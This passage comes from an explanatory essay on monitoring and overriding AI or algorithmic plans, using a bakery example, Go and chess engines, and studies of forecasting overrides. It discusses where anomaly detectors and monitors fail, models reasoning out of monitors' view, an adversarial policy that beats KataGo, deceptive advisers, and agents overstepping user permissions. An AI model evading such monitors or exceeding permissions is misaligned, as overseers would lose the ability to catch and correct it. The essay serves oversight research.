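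In another test, Dubey made the agent choose its words more randomly. The detector flagged 36% of the healthy runs, even after recalibration on runs with the same setting. So differences in style caused many false alarms without any new strategy. The overseer needs new healthy runs after every change of model or settings. We still don't know how the detector would react if a familiar model found a better strategy.

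Fixed checks carried over much better. Dubey wrote programs that recalculated an agent's stated total from the tool results it had received and confirmed that it had made every required call. On 120 later runs, these checks caught 93% of the failures and flagged none of the 64 good runs. Without changes, they also caught all 110 failures on Llama and flagged none of the ten good runs. The total must be correct whatever plan the agent follows, so the arithmetic check does not depend on the plan being familiar. The check on required calls is riskier because it would wrongly flag an agent that had found a way to do the task without one of them.

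### Comparing a run with its own forecast

The overseer can also replace the record of past runs with the planner's forecast for the current one. Suppose the scheduling program predicts that the van will stop at the depot for 18 ± 4 minutes and that its maximum distance from the hotel will be 12 ± 1 km. With these numbers in the formula, the depot plan's score drops from 5.5 to about 0.4. If the van stays at the depot for an hour, the score rises to about 7.4. The detector therefore no longer flags the unusual plan, but it does flag a departure from it.

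Dubey's network bases its predictions on how earlier runs usually continued, so it would not predict the trip north. A forecast from the planner reflects what this particular plan is meant to do. But it also contains the planner's mistakes, so a detector that relies on it would still pass the loading-bay plan. Such a detector therefore works best alongside invariants and milestones that the overseer has chosen independently.

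### Finding the mistake in a long run

Real mistakes can be harder to find than the ones researchers insert. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, had people mark the first mistake in 2,518 real runs from coding, computer use and scientific data analysis. After a first mistake, the agents solved the task only 30.5% of the time. In 84% of the failed coding and computer-use runs, the final step looked correct on its own.

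A mistake made further mistakes much more likely. In coding, agents got the next step wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. There may therefore be more errors to detect some time after the first mistake than when it happens.

Evidence that an agent is failing can appear late in a run. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) had three language models read failed conversations and agent runs and rate how relevant each turn was to the failure. Only 5–11% of turns received a high rating, and on average the first of these came 59–84% of the way through, depending on the dataset. The models also knew how each run had ended, which makes early signs easier to recognise than they would be during the run.

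Rahman and colleagues asked six large language models to find the first mistake in each failed run. The best was exactly right in 27% of coding runs and 32% of computer-use runs. Deciding whether a run contained any mistake was easier, but the models made very different errors. GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the coding runs with mistakes, but its precision implies that it also flagged about 55% of those without. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 32% of the runs with mistakes and about 17% of those without. Newer models may do better.

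The researchers also trained a much smaller model, Scout, on the human labels, and it located mistakes better than the large models. When Scout chose the best of several finished attempts, success on a set of computer-use tasks rose from 82% to 90%. This does not show that Scout would make a good alarm, because choosing among attempts only requires ranking them, whereas an alarm has to decide whether a single run is bad enough to interrupt.

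The successful runs came from many models and may well have included unusual solutions, but Rahman and colleagues did not report false alarms separately for those. Someone could sort the successful runs by how much they differ from the rest and compare the false-alarm rates. The result would still apply mainly to plans that people can follow, because the people who labelled the runs had to recognise the mistakes.

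### Scores that require no understanding

A rule that ignores the content of a run can sometimes find the labelled mistake. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, recorded agents serving simulated airline and shop customers. In most failures, the agent gave up and passed the customer to a human. No single action causes such a failure, so the label went to the step where the agent gave up. In the three groups of runs where this was most common, always choosing the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, and none of the methods they tested did better.

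They then replayed the runs to look for steps that had actually made success impossible. Only 66 of 596 failures contained one. When they counted only these verified steps, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

Comparison with simple rules weakens some earlier claims more than others. Naagarajan and Streif examined ten published results on a collection of failed runs by teams of agents. Six clearly beat the best simple rule. One of those six methods found the labelled step 52% of the time, while always naming the first step would have scored 16%. The other four results did not clearly beat such a rule.

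TrajAD's 54% needs a similar comparison, because the paper favoured inserting errors away from the start of a run and compared its system only with other language models. Trajectory Guard's results could also partly reflect plan length, because inserting steps makes a plan longer. In the customer-service runs, counting the steps alone ranked a failed run above a successful one 72% of the time. Rahman and colleagues' main finding is less vulnerable to such shortcuts, because the first mistakes in their runs were spread over many positions and a shortcut could only have raised the large models' low scores.

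### When failures are rare

Even an accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms if nearly all plans are good. Suppose 1% of plans are bad, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 plans, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad plans | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good plans | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are real, or about 15%. In general, if a fraction π of plans are bad, the share of real alarms is

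caught × π / [caught × π + flagged × (1 − π)],

where "caught" is the share of bad plans that the detector flags and "flagged" is the share of good ones.

Trajectory Guard's results on altered plans imply almost exactly these rates. In the test, 94% of its alarms were correct because nearly half of the plans were bad. The customer-service runs show the same effect. At one setting, 98% of the alarms from Naagarajan and Streif's combined detector were correct, but 87% of the runs had failed. They calculated that 25% of the alarms would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did.

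An alarm that is right 15% of the time can still be useful. The overseer would find 90 of the 100 bad plans by reviewing the 585 flagged ones instead of all 10,000. But a rule that stopped every flagged plan would stop more than five good plans for each bad one.

The average false-alarm rate can also hide a much higher rate on unfamiliar plans. Suppose 990 of 9,900 good plans are of an unfamiliar kind, and the detector flags 396 of them (40%). If it also flags 99 of the 8,910 familiar ones, the overall rate is still 5%, but four out of five false alarms are on unfamiliar plans. A test without unfamiliar plans would give a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

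The overseer cannot easily fix this by adding a second detector. If two detectors with the rates in the table made independent errors, about 77% of the plans that both flagged would be bad. But if each flags 40% of the unfamiliar good plans and rarely flags familiar ones, only about a third of the plans that both flag will be bad, even if their errors are otherwise independent. The second detector should therefore measure something other than familiarity, such as whether the agent's arithmetic is right.

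### Looking inside the model

Naagarajan and Streif's best single signal came from the agent's internal activity, the thousands of numbers that its neural network computes to choose its next word. They recorded these numbers just before each step, applied the distance formula used for the bakery's van, and scored each run by its highest result. A failed run scored higher than a successful one 79% of the time, compared with 55% for a method based on the run's text. In a separate test on failures without any tool error, the figure for the internal signal was only 62%.

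Only 64 of the 660 runs in the main test succeeded, which is too few to show how the detector treats different kinds of success. The detector also needs recalibration for each new agent. Its formula measures unfamiliarity, so a good plan that produces unusual internal activity might trigger an alarm.

In 2022, Paul Christiano and the Alignment Research Center, the research organisation he founded, proposed *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which asks whether an output arose for the usual reasons. It has three steps:

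1. Collect cases in which the model predicted a good result and the result really was good.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the model's internal workings, of why it made those predictions.
3. In a new case, check whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction, and raise an alarm if it does not.

Suppose the scheduling program predicts that the hotel will confirm each delivery. In the trusted cases, it predicts this because it calculates that the cake will reach the kitchen. It makes the same prediction about the depot plan for the same reason, although the route is new. In the loading-bay plan, the prediction depends on the driver's scan instead. An ideal detector of this kind would flag the loading-bay plan and pass the depot plan, the opposite of what the simple detector did.

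Nobody can yet produce such explanations for a large neural network, and it is unclear how detailed they should be. Every new plan changes some of the calculation, so a very detailed explanation would fail for the depot plan too, while a vague one, such as "the driver does something at the hotel", would still apply to the loading bay.

Researchers have therefore tested simpler substitutes, mostly statistics of a model's internal activity. In 2025, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose tried many of them on "quirky" language models, which Belrose and others had earlier trained to make systematic mistakes in certain contexts. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. The researchers concluded that the technique might suit low-stakes uses but needed better detectors and tests before high-stakes use.

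Developers have a growing reason to improve these methods. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's researchers worry about losing the ability to catch problems by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning. They found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

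Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. The team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how neural networks work, but now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

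## Asking for a judgement midway

When a detector flags a run or the van misses a milestone, the overseer has to find out whether the plan is really failing. One option is to ask a human expert, the planner or another machine. They may only need to judge the position that the strange first step has led to, rather than whether the step was a good idea, which was too hard to tell before the plan began.

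Suppose the bakery's van is at the depot at 2.25. An ordinary satnav can calculate that the drive from there to the hotel takes fifty minutes, so a van that leaves at 2.30 will arrive at 3.20. The satnav can assess this position even though it would never have proposed the depot and would have ranked the road north below the road to the bridge. How early in a plan a judge can make such an assessment varies a great deal. Games are a good place to study this, because every position is recorded and each game eventually has a winner.

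### AlphaGo's fourth and fifth games

In game 4 against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo had built a large area in the centre of the board. Lee broke into it with move 78, to which AlphaGo had given a tiny probability. AlphaGo's reply, move 79, was a mistake. According to Hassabis's tweets, quoted in NPR's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016), the value network still gave AlphaGo about a 70% chance of winning at move 79. Its estimate "dived" only at move 87, after Lee had made four more moves.

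AlphaGo's search procedure may be one reason for the delay. It mostly explores moves that the policy network rates as likely, so it may have neglected move 78 and, once that was played, the next few moves Lee needed to follow it up. As an invented example, suppose that Lee needed three particular moves to exploit the mistake, and that the search spent one in 20 of its tries on the right move each time. Only one try in 8,000 would reach the bad result, which would hardly change the average. The share would rise to one in 400 after Lee played the first of the three moves, and to one in 20 after the second. The real search shifts its tries towards replies that turn out well for the opponent, but only after it has found them.

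The value network can also be wrong about the position itself. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, recalls that the program developed a "delusion" in about one game in five, meaning a hole in its knowledge that could last for tens of moves. Silver used this figure to predict a 4–1 victory. He got the score right, but he could not use the figure to predict which game AlphaGo would lose.

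After its estimate fell, AlphaGo played some strange moves that lost points, according to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*. Hall, in *Lee Sedol scores his first win against Google DeepMind's AlphaGo*, quotes Mile Gu, an academic in Singapore, who explains that when every reasonable move seems to lose, a program that maximises its chance of winning will choose moves that work unless the opponent finds the one right reply. Lee found those replies. The professional commentator An Younggil thought the losing move was AlphaGo's move 105. If so, the game could still be saved when the estimate fell, though perhaps only by another player.

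Two days later, in game 5, AlphaGo made an exchange at move 58 that let Lee kill a group of its stones. Silver says the team was convinced that this was another delusion. The European champion Fan Hui, in his commentary *Challenge Match*, looked at AlphaGo's data and found that its estimate had barely changed. Michael Redmond thought the mistake had cost only about five points. Hassabis (2016) writes in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* that commentators went back and forth about who was ahead. The game stayed close until the end, and AlphaGo won.

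| | Game 4 | Game 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious move | 79 | 58 |
| Estimate at the time or soon after | About 70% at move 79 | Over 70% at move 68 |
| Later estimates | Collapsed at move 87 | 84% at move 90, 92% at move 144 |
| Result for AlphaGo | Loss | Win |

An overseer who checked the estimate once, when it stood at about 70%, would have got the same answer in both games. Silver concludes from game 5 that people have to trust a system whose judgement exceeds their own, but that would have been bad advice at move 79 of game 4.

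The team could have combined its worry with the record of delusions. Suppose experts see an apparent blunder in 90% of the games with a delusion and in 30% of those without one. If one game in five has a delusion, the chance of one after an apparent blunder is

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 43%.

On these numbers, the team was right to worry but had no reason to be convinced.

### KataGo's confidence in lost games

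KataGo, the program that later endorsed move 37, is much stronger than any human player. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless describes an opponent that beat KataGo in over 97% of games. The opponent loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to form a large group of stones that loops around and connects to itself, and then capturing the whole group.

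For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's value network put its chance of winning above 99%. The estimate then fell sharply, often just one move before the opponent captured a group of its stones. In one game described on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the estimate was over 90% by move 9. The opponent began to surround the group at move 74, and until move 189 KataGo could still have saved it with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might have found.

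In another game, the estimate swung back and forth before the opponent captured the group at move 273:

| Move | KataGo's estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | Under 1% |
| 254 | Over 99% |
| 266 | Under 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | Under 1% |

An overseer who knows nothing about Go could tell that something was wrong with these estimates. If a program's estimates are right on average, Ville's inequality limits how often they can swing. The chance of an estimate of 99% ever falling to 1%, or an estimate of 1% rising to 99%, is at most about 1%. For a fall from 91% to 1%, it is at most about 9%. Under that assumption, the swings up to move 254 had a probability below one in a thousand, and those up to move 272 had a probability of about one in a billion. The overseer could conclude that KataGo's estimates for this position were unreliable, but could not tell from the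 swings alone who was winning. This test would not have helped in the more typical games, where the estimate stayed above 99% until it was too late.

Letting the planner search for longer helped only a little. KataGo's strength depends on how many steps its search takes before each move. With about 4,000 steps, it is already much stronger than the best humans. With ten million, which would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it still lost 36 of 50 games. When tested on positions from five games, KataGo failed to find the correct move even with a billion steps.

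A second program may share the same weakness. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the trick from the game records and used it to beat both KataGo and Leela Zero, another superhuman program, without a computer's help. Other people have beaten several more programs the same way. An overseer who used Leela Zero to check KataGo's estimate might therefore have gotten the same wrong answer.

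The opponent's estimates changed much more slowly than KataGo's and were less confident. Wang and colleagues do not report whether these estimates would have made a good alarm. But a program that loses to amateurs can still have useful experience of the positions that a stronger program misjudges. The amateurs can be useful too, because they would have seen that the group was in danger.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to include positions of this kind in its training. The original opponent then won none of its 50 games against a new version that used a small amount of search. After further training, the opponent won 47% of 400 games against that version, which now used about 4,000 search steps per move. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested further defences, including a new professional-level program with a different type of neural network, which lost in the same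 way. The suspected cause, according to the paper, is self-play. A program that practises only against itself may settle on a way of judging groups that works in its own games but fails badly on groups like these.

### Asking an agent how confident it is

A language-model agent usually has no value network, but the overseer can ask it how confident it is. Agents often misjudge even how far they have got, which is an easier question. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models answer difficult questions by searching the web and give a confidence score between 0 and 100 at every step.

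They measured how well the scores separated successes from failures with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run has a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On average across models and question sets, the AUROC was 0.85 at the end of a run but no more than 0.60 halfway through. Measures based on the probabilities of the model's words did no better at that stage. Even when runs were 90% complete, the AUROC of every measure was still below 0.70.

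Halfway through a run, an alarm based on these scores would have been of little use. If the overseer had flagged every run with a confidence below 80 at that point, 68% of the alarms would have been correct. But 62% of all runs failed, so flagging runs at random would have been correct almost as often. At the end of the run, 95% of the alarms were correct, although they caught fewer than half of the failures.

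Li and colleagues attribute the difference to changes of direction. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched for ambassadors, then for teachers of Nobel laureates, and then combined the two. Its confidence fell from 70 to 55 over these searches, but the last search led it to the correct answer, Francis Bartels. In the set with the most changes of direction, 87% of runs had at least one, and the average was 8.5.

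Just before an agent's last change of direction, confidence had little connection with success. Five steps later, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5. The pattern also held among questions of similar difficulty. But an overseer cannot wait for the last change, because nobody knows during the run whether another will follow. The overseer also cannot know exactly when a run is half over.

The wording of the question may be part of the problem. In the main experiments, the agents rated how likely the next action was to find relevant information, not how likely they were to answer correctly. Two other wordings, tested with one model, also produced confidence ratings that were a poor guide until near the end. But both asked about the chance of success along the current path, which the agent might soon abandon. An overseer would do better to ask how likely the agent is to succeed, allowing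 for changes of approach. The experiments did not test whether agents can answer that question.

Confidence was more informative when agents worked on a computer's command line. Halfway through these tasks, three models' confidence had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78. Agents create and change files as they work, so their earlier choices limit later ones. They also changed direction much less often. Many physical plans may be more like these tasks. For example, once the van has gone north with the cake, the program cannot simply start again from the bakery.

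Li and colleagues also tried an outside judge. They gave a newer model, GLM-5.1, the records of unfinished runs by GLM-4.7 and had it look for signs such as repeated failed searches. These were the AUROCs:

| Share of run completed | GLM-4.7's own confidence | GLM-5.1's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 100% | 0.93 | 0.81 |

The outside judge did better than the agent during the run but worse at the end. The comparison used one pair of models and one set of questions, so the size of the difference may not carry over to others. But the judge did not need to know the answer to notice that an agent kept searching without success.

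In other experiments, the researchers compared interrupting an agent when its confidence fell with letting it finish and restarting if its final confidence was low. Restarting gave more correct answers for a similar number of steps. It suits web searches because a failed search leaves nothing to repair, but it would be a poor policy for an event such as a wedding, where a failed attempt can't simply be repeated.

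### Advice from people who may be lying

An overseer who consults several experts may get conflicting advice and be unable to judge it. In 2023, volunteers tested this situation in a game they called Deception Chess, to learn whether people could use advice from AI systems that might be deceiving them. A weak player faced a computer opponent meant to be too strong for them. Three better players advised the weak player on every move, but two of the three secretly wanted the player to lose.

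The organiser completed only two games, one win and one loss:

| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Rated roughly 800–900 | New to chess |
| Advisers | Rated roughly 1500–1600 | Rated roughly 1900 |
| Computer's official rating | 1600 | 1400 |
| Result for the player | Win | Loss |

The organiser thought the first computer's true strength was only 1200–1300. By the Elo formula, a player rated 850 has about a 9% chance against an opponent rated 1250, so the advice probably helped. But the player did not work out whom to trust, and at the end put a 70% chance on one of the liars being the honest adviser. The liars had given mostly good advice early to gain trust, and one of them talked the player out of a poor move that the honest adviser had suggested. Later, the honest adviser recommended a sacrifice that should have led to an easy win, but everyone found it suspicious and the player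 chose something else.

In game 2, the player could take a rook with a knight. The honest adviser insisted that this was a terrible blunder, but time was short and the player took the rook at once. The computer then took the player's queen. Before the move, the player had to choose between advisers who disagreed. Anyone who knew the rules could see the mistake one move later, but by then the player had already lost the queen.

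Because the player in game 2 was so new to chess, the advisers could rarely discuss more than a move or two ahead. They mostly had to argue from general principles, which made it harder for the honest adviser to defend his suggestions. This suggests that advice becomes less useful as the gap in skill grows. But the player was also confused about chess notation and did not know that there were two liars, so one cannot tell from these games how much the gap mattered.

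One reader of the results pointed out that a player can learn which advisers to trust by seeing how their earlier suggestions turned out. The overseer of a running plan can do the same. This exposes an adviser who is often wrong, but not one who gives good advice until the decision that matters most.

Experts can also study a planner before they have to judge its plans. In work first published in 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for unfamiliar ideas in AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that also plays chess. They extracted patterns from its internal activity and kept those that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples. Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these ideas. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, all four did better on new positions of the same kind.

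This is encouraging because some of the best players in the world could learn from AlphaZero's moves, including ones they found hard. But four players are too few to show how large the benefit is. The researchers also chose positions that illustrated particular ideas. During a real game, nobody tells the expert which idea the planner is using, or whether it has made a mistake.

### What a weaker judge can read

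A judge with no special knowledge of the planner needs a simple way to evaluate a position. Chess players often add up the values of the pieces, with a pawn worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. This count shows what went wrong in the second Deception Chess game, where the player won material worth 5 points and lost material worth 9.

Counting is much less reliable when a strong engine starts with fewer pieces. LeelaQueenOdds, a version of the engine Leela Chess Zero, plays without its queen and still beats many good amateurs online. At the start, the human leads by 39 points to 30. If the engine later wins a rook without giving anything up, the human still leads by 34 to 30, and a judge who only counts will think the engine is losing. The change in the count is a better guide, but it can also mislead if the engine gives up a piece for an attack.

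A strong conventional engine can make a different mistake. It may correctly find that the side without the queen loses with perfect play, but the human will not play perfectly. The overseer therefore has to ask how the game is likely to go between the players who will actually continue it. KataGo's estimates had a related problem because it had learned them from games against itself, and its unusual opponent played differently.

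When there is no opponent, a weaker judge is more useful for confirming that a plan can still succeed than for showing that it cannot. Let V(s) be the chance of success from situation s with the best possible continuation, and W(s) the chance if the weaker judge takes over. Then

V(s) ≥ W(s),

because the judge's own continuation is one of the possibilities. If the satnav finds a route from the depot that arrives by twenty past three, the cake can still get there on time, provided the map is right. If it finds no route that arrives by four, the scheduling program may know about a boat.

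A high W means that someone else could take over from the planner, which may be all the overseer needs to know for now. It does not prove that the planner will succeed. KataGo, for example, lost a group that a beginner could have saved.

No published study seems to have measured how many further moves a weaker engine must see before it can tell whether a stronger engine's move was good or bad. Free chess and Go programs would make such a study fairly cheap. Researchers could collect moves by a strong engine that a weaker one ranks low, including both brilliant moves and mistakes. The strong engine would then play on for both sides, while the weaker one estimated the chance of winning after each move.

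The AUROC before the move is played would measure whether the weaker engine can rank moves in advance. The AUROC after two, ten or thirty further moves would measure how soon it can judge the move from the resulting positions. The researchers would also have to record when each mistake became irreparable. A judge that needs thirty moves to recognise a mistake is fast enough if the opponent takes a hundred moves to surround a group of stones in Go, but too slow if the opponent can capture a queen on the next move in chess.

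They could not rely entirely on another engine to decide which moves were good. An engine with KataGo's weakness might label the moves that lost the group as sound, and a weaker engine that made the same mistake would then appear an excellent judge. Strong human players would have to check at least some of the labels, especially in positions that rarely arise in the engines' own games.

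## Deciding whether to stop, override or let it run

A missed milestone or an expert's doubts rarely make an overseer certain that a plan is failing. The right decision depends on how likely failure is and how much harm each possible mistake would do.

### The stopping rule

Let p be the probability that the plan is bad, V the value forfeited by stopping a good plan, and L the loss avoided by stopping a bad one. Stopping is better on average when

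pL > (1 − p)V, or equivalently p > V/(V + L).

If V is 1 and L is 9, the overseer should stop as soon as the probability of a bad plan exceeds 10%.

Suppose it is half past three and the manager can still give up on the van and send a spare cake by taxi for £60. If no cake arrives by four, the bakery loses £600. Sending the spare wastes £60 if the van would have arrived in time and saves £540 if it would not, so the threshold is 60/(60 + 540) = 10%. An alarm that is right only 15% of the time, which can happen when failures are rare, therefore justifies sending the taxi. If V and L were equal, the threshold would be 50% and the same alarm would not justify overriding the plan.

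Only future gains and losses count, because nobody can recover what the plan has already cost. But the value of stopping can change as the plan proceeds. Let G be the value of continuing if the plan is good, B the value of continuing if it is bad, and S the value of stopping now. Then V = G − S and L = S − B, so the threshold is

(G − S)/(G − B).

Suppose a program has planned the replacement of the bakery's oven over a weekend. Success is worth £1,000 and failure costs £1,000.

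| Moment | Value of stopping then | Stop if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone touches the old oven | £0 | 50% |
| Old oven out, new one not yet connected | −£800 | 90% |
| New oven connected, old one still in the yard | −£200 | 60% |

A 70% chance of failure is a good reason not to start, but it doesn't justify stopping once the kitchen has no oven. If stopping then would cost more than £1,000, even certain failure wouldn't justify stopping. The hedge funds of August 2007 faced a similar problem, since they could stop only by selling at bad prices.

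### Waiting for more information

The rule assumes that the overseer must decide now. Suppose it is only three o'clock, and the manager sees a 20% chance that the cake will not arrive in time. Sending the taxi costs £60, while doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.2 × £600 = £120. But the taxi doesn't have to leave until half past three. If the manager can tell from the van's position by then whether the cake will be late, she will need the taxi only one time in five, so waiting has an expected cost of £12, which is £48 less than sending the taxi now.

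Waiting is worth less when the information it provides is less reliable. If the position at half past three reveals 90% of the failing deliveries but also makes 10% of the good ones look bad, the expected cost is £27.60, so waiting is worth £32.40. Waiting would be a mistake if the delay itself cost more than that, or if the last taxi might leave in the meantime.

### Checking just before irreversible steps

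Suppose a plan has ten steps, and the eighth cannot be undone. A fault is equally likely to enter at any of the first seven steps, and the overseer can make only one thorough check. A check just before step 4 can find faults from only the first three steps. A check just before step 8 can find faults from all seven. A check after step 8 can also find them, but too late to stop that step.

The check has to come early enough for the overseer to stop the plan. If a fault also does damage before step 8, the overseer needs earlier checks too. Postponing the irreversible step can also help. For example, the bakery could keep its old oven in the yard for a week before selling it.

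Asking a person for permission at that point is not a reliable check. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, some of which went beyond what the agent should have done. Participants approved 40% to 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, depending on the permission system. A prompt such as "Send payment?" is easy to approve out of habit. It would be better to have the person confirm a specific fact first, such as whether the invoice matches an order.

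### Pausing, shrinking, reverting and replacing

Stopping for good is only one of the overseer's options.

| Response | Example | Works well if | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | The van waits at the depot | Little gets worse during the wait | The cake warms up |
| Shrink | Only one of two ovens follows the new schedule | The smaller version would show the same faults | Some faults appear only at full scale |
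| Revert | The bakery returns to last week's schedule | The old plan still works | Completed steps may have changed the situation |
| Replace | A taxi brings a spare cake | The new plan doesn't share the old one's fault | The same planner may repeat its mistake |

When the overseer is unsure about a plan, shrinking it makes sense if losses grow faster than the plan does, or if the smaller version will soon show whether the plan works. Otherwise, if gains and losses are both proportional to size, half the plan has half the expected value, so it is better to run all of it or none.

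Replacing a plan is tempting when the planner can produce a new one in seconds. Production planners call it *nervousness* when a schedule keeps changing in response to small changes in the data. Each revision may force suppliers to change deliveries and staff to change shifts, even if the new schedule is hardly better than the old one.

Suppose two routes to the hotel take equally long. Every ten minutes, the scheduling program makes new estimates of both times, with random errors that have a standard deviation of three minutes. If it always chooses the route with the lower estimate, it will switch at half of the updates and gain nothing. If it switches only when the other route is estimated to be at least ten minutes faster, it will switch at about 1% of updates. Planners can also freeze the next few hours or days of a schedule, or make the program penalize every change. These remedies slow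 the response to real problems, so the overseer should make an exception when something the plan requires is no longer true.

Frequent replanning can also hide a failure. Each new plan comes with a new forecast, so a van that is 20 minutes late counts as on time again. After three such revisions, the cake is an hour late, but the van is on time by the latest plan. The manager should keep comparing the van's progress with the original forecast.

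### When overrides helped and when they hurt

An *override* is a human decision to replace or change what the planner prescribed. Retailers and warehouses have tested whether overrides improve results, often by allowing them only in randomly chosen cases.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a car parts retailer where software recommended which products to remove from which stores and merchants could overrule it. For each product, the retailer followed the software in a random 15% of stores and the merchants in the rest. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. They increased profits for products whose sales were still growing but reduced profits for mature and declining products.

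Human intervention did better in a later experiment at a spare-parts chain. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, let merchants change the demand forecasts that went into a stocking algorithm. This raised profitability by an average of 4.92% compared with leaving everything to the software, possibly because the merchants contributed what they knew about demand while the algorithm still worked out what to stock. But the two experiments differed in other ways, so they do not prove that correcting an input is better than overruling a decision.

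Even a well-informed person adds some noise. Let ε be the algorithm's forecast error and η the person's adjustment. The variance of the new error is

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η).

Leaving aside any constant bias, the adjustments improve accuracy only if cov(ε, η) is below −½ var(η), where ε is the algorithm's error (forecast minus true value) and η is the adjustment. For a single forecast, the adjustment must go in the right direction and be less than twice as large as the error. If the algorithm predicts 100 sales and the true figure is 120, raising the forecast to 130 makes it more accurate, but raising it to 150 makes it less accurate.

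In their web appendix, Kesavan and colleagues report that the merchants met this condition. The merchants' adjustments added 2,361 to the variance but removed 4,130 by offsetting the algorithm's errors. When the researchers divided the 17,476 products into ten groups by gross margin, the top two groups accounted for 97% of the net gain in profit, while adjustments reduced profits in three of the lower groups. Merchants were again especially helpful with growing products. These have a short sales history, so a merchant may well know something that is not yet in the data.

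Limiting the number of overrides can make people choose them more carefully. *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 553 workers who restocked vending machines in China. Workers who could override the software freely cut inventory by 1.95%, but sales also fell by 1.19%. Workers who could reduce the recommended quantity for at most two products per machine cut inventory by 1.28% without harming sales, because they picked better products to override. The limit helped most with experienced workers and with growing products.

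Some overrides show that a plan is hard to carry out. At warehouses of the Chinese retail group Alibaba, an algorithm tells packers which items to put in which box and in what order. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which increased packing time. Sometimes the packers knew of a better solution, and sometimes they were unwilling or unable to follow the instructions exactly.

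Sun and colleagues built an algorithm that predicted when packers were likely to switch to a larger box and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. They randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. For the targeted packages, the new one lowered the rate of switching from 29.5% to 23.8% and the average packing time by 4.5%. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* developed a better ordering system from the changes that supermarket managers consistently made to automatic orders. An overseer can therefore learn something from repeated overrides even if the individual decisions are poor.

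### Adjusting demand forecasts

Forecasters at many companies routinely adjust what their software predicts. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) checked more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies against actual demand. On average, adjustments improved accuracy at three of the companies. Large adjustments tended to help, but small ones often did harm. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones.

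*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports from the same data that forecasters adjusted 75% of the forecasts on average, and that some seemed to make tiny changes just to show they were doing their job. Large adjustments take more nerve, so people tend to make them only for a good reason. At the companies other than the retailer, adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points, but more than a third of the upward ones went in the wrong direction. If these companies had allowed only downward adjustments, the improvement would have been over 20 points.

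At the retailer, upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%. The forecasters did better than these figures suggest, because they were often estimating how much stock would prevent a shortage, which is more than the most likely demand. Before judging whether an override was a mistake, the overseer should find out what the person who made it was trying to achieve.

More recent evidence is less favourable to forecasters. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically helped for just over half of products. Forecasters seemed to respond to irrelevant cues, and there was little evidence that they made good use of information the algorithm lacked. *Light-touch forecasting* (2025) tested a method that limits planners' involvement. It was about as accurate as more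 traditional methods, and in an online experiment it cut planning time by 38%.

These studies suggest asking anyone who wants to override a plan what they know that the planner did not. "The bridge is closed" is a good answer, but "This route looks wrong" is not. The company should record the answer so that it can later check which reasons were sound. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively.

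The evidence comes from decisions that people understood and had made many times. People might do worse when overriding an opaque plan, because they know less about what the planner took into account. But average profits and forecast errors are weak evidence of whether people can prevent a rare disaster.

### Losing faith after a mistake

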